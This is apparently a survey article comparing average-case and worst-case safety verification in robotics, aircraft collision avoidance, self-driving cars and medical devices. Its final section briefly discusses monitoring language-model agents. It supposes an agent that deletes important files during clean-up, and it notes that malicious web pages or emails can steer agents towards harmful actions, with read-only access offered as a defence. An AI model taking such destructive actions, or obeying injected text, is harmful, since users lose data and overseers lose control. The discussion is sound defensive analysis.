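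Both neural policies had passed the same check with no violations, so the certificate gave no indication of this difference. The hardware tests did not check the 1% figure either, because they measured settling times, tracking errors and returns rather than a failure rate. Ten successful runs would only show that the failure probability is below about 26%.

Policies from the first stage of training had also passed verification for the small initial region. On the quadrotor task, neither of these two policies completed the course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The second simulator may have behaved differently, or the course may have taken the drone outside the verified region, and the certificate covered neither case.

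### Predicted and observed failures

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) directly compares predictions with the behavior of hardware. The robot hands an object to a person and lets go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking, in position and pulling on the object.

| Method | Successful handovers |
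|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | 99.999% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Real robot with ten volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Simulation after adjustment | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |

The real failure rate was more than 20,000 times the one from model checking. The calculation was correct for the model, but the model used rough guesses for sensor reliability and left out the possibility of the robot dropping the object. In the first simulation, by contrast, the grip failed too often, 20% of the time instead of about 3%. Webster and colleagues then adjusted the simulator to match the failures they had seen on the robot, so the close agreement in the last row doesn't count as a successful prediction.

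Corsi and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging for worst-case methods. Their robot uses a large neural network to interpret images and instructions. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, then chooses the action from distance readings and a short summary produced by the large one. They verified only the small network, but for every possible summary, so a misread image can't invalidate the result. For the physical robot, the verified region covered 77.1% of the small network's possible inputs, and a shield checked actions in the rest.

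The real robot collided in none of 18 runs with the shield and in five of 18 (28%) without it. It completed its task in 61% of runs either way. In simulation, similar policies without a shield had collided in only 1.3% to 2.7% of runs. The collision rate therefore didn't carry over to hardware, but the shield's protection apparently did, as long as the distance sensors were accurate. However, zero collisions in 18 runs is still compatible with a collision probability of up to 15%.

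Passing a simulated test also doesn't reliably predict whether a new robot design will work in reality. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents design robots to cross a course. When designs by one of these agents, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in simulation, 67% also crossed the real course. One round of feedback from the real failures raised this to 83%.

Some recent simulators learn from recorded robot data to predict what will happen after each action. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates, with 20 real trials per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. These simulators are useful for ranking policies, but a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted failure rates are correct. For example, predicted failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% would correlate perfectly with real rates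 of 10%, 20% and 30%.

A simulator may also predict the wrong kind of failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares failures in learned simulators with those in a reference environment. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth in one environment and grasped the basket in the other. Both runs count as failures, so the success rates would match. Similarly, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a policy may place objects as accurately on hardware as in simulation while exceeding its force limits.

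Simulation can still reduce the number of real tests needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* uses paired real and simulated runs to correct the simulator's bias, and reports similar bounds with 20–25% less hardware effort.

### The shortage of closed-loop benchmarks

It is hard to tell how well closed-loop verification methods would carry over to real systems, because researchers mostly test them on different tasks. Because of the lack of standard benchmarks noted earlier, Marzari and colleagues compare tools only on single decisions under sensor noise, for an aircraft system and three small control tasks.

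A benchmark for single decisions needs only a network, a set of inputs and a list of forbidden outputs, and a standard file format already exists for these. A closed-loop benchmark must also specify how the machine moves, what can go wrong, how likely it is and how long the policy must stay safe. Marzari and colleagues attribute the shortage of closed-loop benchmarks to the difficulty of modelling these things. Developers do compare some closed-loop tools in the friendly competition mentioned earlier, but a shared model is not enough to check whether a predicted failure rate is right. Checking that would require running the same policies repeatedly on hardware and counting the failures.

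## What has each criterion shown in aviation, driving and medicine?

Researchers have applied both criteria to aircraft collision avoidance, which makes it the best field for comparing them. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that includes ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft.

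TCAS follows hand-written rules that extend both flight paths in straight lines and assume the pilot will respond after five seconds. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and follow its advice. The rules work less well when people don't behave as assumed. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS instructed one crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend and collided with an aircraft whose crew was obeying TCAS.

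### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table computed from an MDP. In the version that gives vertical advice, the state is the two aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close. The intruder's vertical acceleration and the pilot's response delay are random.

The unsafe event is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. ACAS X assigns a large penalty to this event and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Its table stores the expected future penalty for each advisory in each state, calculated from a Bellman equation that minimizes the penalty instead of maximizing the probability of success. ACAS X gives the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

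The calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the calculation took about ten minutes on one processor thread and produced a table of about 300 MB.

This is an average-case criterion, so the best policy sometimes allows a small risk to avoid disturbing the pilot. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert. An alert that lowers the probability of a near collision from 0.3% to 0.1% reduces the expected near-collision penalty by 2, which is more than the penalty for the alert, so the system issues it. An alert that lowers the probability from 0.1% to 0.05% reduces the expected penalty by only 0.5, so the system doesn't issue it.

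Some of the resulting advice surprised TCAS specialists. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, waiting to issue an advisory can be best. Random movements may soon put one above the other, and an early advisory might send the pilot the wrong way.

Regulators compare collision avoidance systems by their risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision when the system is used divided by the probability when it is not. In the simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the ratio was 0.090 for TCAS and 0.048 for ACAS X, which also issued 40% fewer alerts. But ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, which its model did not represent.

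### What worst-case proofs found

A low average risk doesn't establish that any particular advisory is safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore identifies the positions and speeds from which following an advisory is guaranteed to avoid a near collision. The guarantee holds if the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot starts to comply within a stated delay and accelerates at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

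For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who does the minimum reaches that rate 3.1 seconds into the climb and has gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. If the climb starts five seconds after the advisory, the advisory must come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. A pilot who climbs faster only increases the separation, so checking this one flight path is enough to cover all the permitted responses.

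That calculation assumes the pilot flies level during the delay. If the pilot might instead accelerate downwards at half of g, the aircraft could be 200 feet lower after five seconds and descending at 80 feet per second. The system would then have to issue the advisory much earlier to guarantee safety.

Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof by computer, then compared the safe regions with a development version of ACAS X, whose table covers 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. They counted a state as a counterexample only if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory would have passed.

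The first comparison required each advisory to be safe if followed forever. It covered the 196 billion states with no advisory already in force and found about 15 billion counterexamples. In one, the aircraft are 20 seconds apart. The ACAS X aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is 600 feet above it, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both continue, the ACAS X aircraft passes safely above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb", and a pilot who levels off in response will be less than 100 feet below the intruder when they meet.

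ACAS X can often correct such advice a few seconds later, so Jeannin and colleagues also tested whether a second advisory could still guarantee safety. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and descending faster. The table's advisory for the lower aircraft is to maintain its descent, but even the strongest later advisory to descend would not get it out of the way in time. An initial advisory to climb would have avoided the conflict.

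These counts don't give a probability of collision, because they weight every state in the table equally, however rarely aircraft encounter it. Some counterexamples may also be harmless, since the safety conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Nor could the comparison prove the whole system safe, because it assumed perfect sensors and checked only the states listed in the table, although ACAS X interpolates between them. It was useful in practice for finding specific faults. The developers had found the "do not climb" fault independently in simulations and were correcting it in a later version.

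*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the two pilots as players in a game and proves that, under stated conditions, the ACAS X aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, though the pilot still has to choose it. The conditions limit the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

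Proofs of this kind now take less human effort. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a method that derives the formula for the safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that such a formula is easier to prove correct if it refers to every future moment, but that an aircraft needs an equivalent formula it can evaluate quickly.

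### A probability for a neural controller

Neural networks can store the advice in far less memory than a table, but only approximately. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) calculated an upper bound on the probability of a near collision when such networks give the advice in VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on ACAS X. VerticalCAS has nine possible advisories and uses a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

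The model moves in one-second steps. The intruder accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or holds its vertical speed, each with probability 1/3. The pilot responds to the advisory from the previous second, and with probability 0.2 accelerates in the opposite direction. A worst-case check would allow the pilot to do this every time. Ten such errors in a row have a probability of about one in ten million, but they could make the system fail the check.

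Like Bacci and Parker's, this method divides the states into boxes, here called cells, and assumes the worst outcome when a cell allows several. A network verifier finds every advisory the network could give in each cell, and the program splits cells with more than one possible advisory, down to a minimum size.

Let A(c) be the set of possible advisories in cell c. Let p_i be the probability of the i-th random outcome, and let C_i(a) be the cells that the aircraft may then enter after advisory a. The bound R satisfies

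R(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ p_i · max over c′ in C_i(a) of R(c′).

The sum averages over the random accelerations, and the two maxima cover the exact state and advisory, which the cell doesn't specify.

Large cells make this bound useless. In a simplified version with the intruder's vertical speed fixed, the first result was a probability of at most 1. The program then split cells further wherever the risk varied a lot between the possible next cells:

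| Largest variation allowed before splitting | Number of cells | Bound 40 seconds before possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| no further splitting | 340,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |

The calculation for the full model took about ten days on nine processor cores. The probability of a near collision, starting 40 seconds before a possible conflict, is at most 0.0473 if both aircraft are in level flight and at most 0.0605 from any state. These bounds were close to estimates from simulated runs. The analysis also revealed an error in how the networks had been generated.

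The bound of about 6% is the risk from the worst starting state in an encounter that has already begun, not the risk per flight, and the assumed pilot often does the opposite of what the system advises. We therefore can't compare it directly with the risk ratio of 0.048, which averages over typical encounters.

The bound also depends on the assumed accelerations, but Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions hold for any permitted response by the pilot. Those regions can be reused for later versions of ACAS X. A probabilistic analysis, such as an earlier one by von Essen and Giannakopoulou that Jeannin and colleagues discuss, has to be repeated for each version.

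### Stress tests and newer networks

Lee and colleagues also compared TCAS and ACAS X directly with adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely failures. They looked for encounters that end in a near collision with one system but not with the other, and found 39.3% more near collisions with TCAS than with ACAS X. In one encounter, TCAS gave its first advice only as the aircraft were crossing in altitude, which left little time to choose the right direction. Because the search targets failures, the 39.3% doesn't measure how much more often TCAS fails in service, but ACAS X is also safer in ordinary simulations.

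Recent work has mostly addressed the neural-network versions of ACAS Xu. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that one of these networks breaks a rule on a random input. It covers only single decisions, as does the standard benchmark for these networks, so it can't detect harmful sequences of advisories like those Bak and Tran found.

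Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead correct the network's mistakes. They run the network on every entry in the original table and copy the entries it gets wrong into a smaller table, called a safety net. In flight, the system looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The combined system was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

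This worst-case guarantee ensures that the system matches the table at every listed point. But the table is an average-case policy, optimized for expected cost, and its advice may sometimes lead to a collision. The guarantee also doesn't cover states between the listed points. An earlier version of the method covered continuous regions, but only for a restricted set of encounters.

### What aviation regulators require

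The risk ratio is an internationally accepted safety measure for collision avoidance, so the main numerical requirement is average-case. Developers estimate this ratio by simulating encounters drawn from models of real air traffic, then use flight tests to check the simulations and find practical problems. For the airliner version of ACAS X, the tests included 279 scripted encounters and a nine-month trial with airline pilots. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues presents stress tests and formal proofs as further ways of finding weaknesses.

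Certification rules for large aircraft combine the two criteria more explicitly. In Europe, a catastrophic failure condition must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, which is a threshold guarantee. It must also not result from any single failure, however improbable. The second rule is a worst-case requirement over a limited set of faults.

By the formula for harmless runs, demonstrating the first figure by flying would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, so this would take them 40 years. The case for a new system therefore has to rest on calculations from the failure rates of its parts.

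A neural network has no parts with known failure rates. According to Christensen and colleagues, statistical testing alone does not satisfy the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which asks for evidence that a network behaves stably across its whole operating range, including unusual cases, and for numerical bounds on how well it generalizes.

### Driving

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is the best-known worst-case model for driving. One of its rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front. Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at speed u. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The required distance is

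d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or 0 if this is negative. The first three terms are the farthest the rear car can travel before stopping, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is one second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 103 metres. The common advice to stay two seconds behind gives 60 metres. If each car is five metres long, the longer gap would reduce a lane's capacity from about 1,700 cars an hour to about 1,000. An average-case analysis could justify a shorter gap if the front car rarely brakes that hard.

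RSS aims to ensure that a car doesn't cause a collision, and that there are no collisions if everyone follows the rules. Another driver may still run into the car. The guarantee also depends on the chosen limits, and on ice the rear car may be unable to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If its sensors miss the car in front, it can't use the calculated distance.

Statistical evidence avoids these assumptions, but requires a great deal of driving. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much, starting from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula for harmless runs also works for miles, if deaths occur independently at a constant rate. For 95% confidence that the rate is below λ deaths per mile, the cars must cover the following distance without a death:

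m = ln(20)/λ = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. If one death occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Meeting it would show only that the cars are no worse than the average human driver on comparable roads. Strictly, the miles count only for the version of the software that drove them, so each major update weakens the evidence.

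Crash rates can be compared over fewer miles when the crashes counted are more common than fatal ones. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, published a comparison with human drivers covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. That was about a fifth of the distance needed to compare death rates, so Waymo's researchers compared the rates of crashes involving reported injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious injuries. All three rates were significantly lower than for human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. This is strong average-case evidence for the roads and conditions in which the service operated, but it doesn't establish how the cars would respond to situations that did not arise.

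Regulators use both criteria here too. A United Nations regulation prohibits automated lane keeping systems from causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. This is a worst-case requirement, but its strength depends on what counts as foreseeable. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an average-case target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 30 miles per hour, the American death rate in RAND's calculation equals about 3.3 deaths in that time. Demonstrating the European figure with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours, or 900 million miles, without a death.

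Many technical standards set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, called safety integrity levels, for individual components. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes an early application to airbags, in which engineers checked two designs against the relevant standards and identified what caused the violations. This calculation is feasible because an airbag system, unlike city traffic, has few states and parts with measurable failure rates.

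### Medicine

Hospitals need platelets to treat patients with bleeding or cancer, but platelets last only about five days. Ordering too few can endanger patients, and ordering too many wastes donations. In 2026, Gross used *COOL-MC*, the tool mentioned earlier in the discussion of bridge maintenance, to check a neural network that decides how many platelets to order.

The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its state includes the day of the week, the number of units of each age in stock and any pending order. Each unit in the model stands for four real platelet pools, and the store holds 30 units. Daily demand is random and never exceeds 20 units. It averages 8 units on Wednesdays and 1.75 on Saturdays. Orders arrive the next morning, and the bank can't order at weekends. In training, the penalty for each unit of unmet demand was five times the penalty for an expired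 unit.

Each day takes two steps in the model, one for the order and one for the demand, so a horizon of 200 steps covers 100 days. Gross checked two main properties:

| Event within 100 days | Learned policy | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stock runs out | 2.9% | about 0.00000003% |
| Store is completely full | 1.05% | 0% |

The learned policy has a 2.9% risk of running out of stock, so it would meet a requirement that the risk be at most 5%. But the best possible policy has almost no risk, so nearly all of the 2.9% is due to the network. Checking the threshold alone would miss this weakness, which is found by comparing the policy with the optimum, as in the Racetrack study. If the risk stayed roughly constant, it would amount to about 10% a year.

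The worst-case criterion doesn't distinguish between these two policies, because every ordering policy fails it. In the model, demand can reach 20 units on both Saturday and Sunday. This is extraordinarily improbable, but it would empty even a full store before any order could arrive.

Gross also calculated a 1.5% probability that the stock runs out without having been below five units beforehand. Such cases make up about half of all stockouts, so staff would often get no warning. The proportion without warning could be higher, because the other half includes runs in which the stock fell below five units weeks earlier and then recovered.

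The calculation covered 5,209 states instead of 1.68 million because it included only those the learned policy can reach. The result depends on the demand model, which comes from a single blood bank and treats each day's demand as independent. A major accident that raises demand for several days would therefore make shortages more likely than calculated.

A pacemaker acts directly on the patient in a closed loop. It senses the heart's activity and delivers an electrical pulse if a beat doesn't come in time, and the pulse affects what it senses next. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a verification method that combines a pacemaker design with a probabilistic model of the heart to calculate the probability that the device operates correctly. Checking the pacemaker alone would leave out the heart's response, so it would be like checking a single collision advisory. But hearts differ between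 patients, so a probability calculated for one heart model may not apply to another.

Medical rules also mix the criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets accuracy requirements for glucose sensors that can control automatic insulin pumps. A study must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of sensor readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) are within 15 mg/dL of the true value. The study data must also contain no case in which the sensor shows a value above 180 mg/dL when the blood glucose is actually below 70, because the pump might then give insulin to a patient whose blood sugar is already too low.

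### Language-model agents

An AI agent that edits files, runs programs or sends emails also follows a policy whose actions have uncertain results. Unlike a collision avoidance system's, its transition probabilities are usually unknown. The number of possible states is huge, because what the agent does next may depend on everything it has read.

One way to get an average-case figure is to learn a small model from the agent's behaviour. AgentGuard, a monitoring framework that Roham Koohestani proposed in 2025, records an agent's inputs and outputs and translates them into a limited set of events. It builds an MDP from these events and updates it as the agent works. A probabilistic model checker then uses the MDP to calculate quantities such as the probability of failure.

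It is hard to get enough data about rare harm. Suppose logs contain 500 occasions when an agent cleaned up files, and on two of them it deleted something important. The estimated risk is 0.4% per occasion, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 1.4%. Over 50 such occasions, the probability of at least one harmful deletion could be from about 2% to 50%. This range also assumes that the occasions are alike. If the agent behaves differently after a confusing instruction, a model that groups all clean-up work together will misestimate the risk in those cases.

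A malicious web page or email can also be written to steer an agent towards harmful actions, so the frequency of such actions in ordinary use doesn't measure this risk. A worst-case guarantee is possible for some simple properties if it doesn't depend on the agent's choices. For example, an agent whose account has only read access to a database can't delete its records, whatever text the agent receives, provided that the access controls work and the agent can't obtain other credentials. This restriction also prevents the agent from doing tasks that require changing the database.
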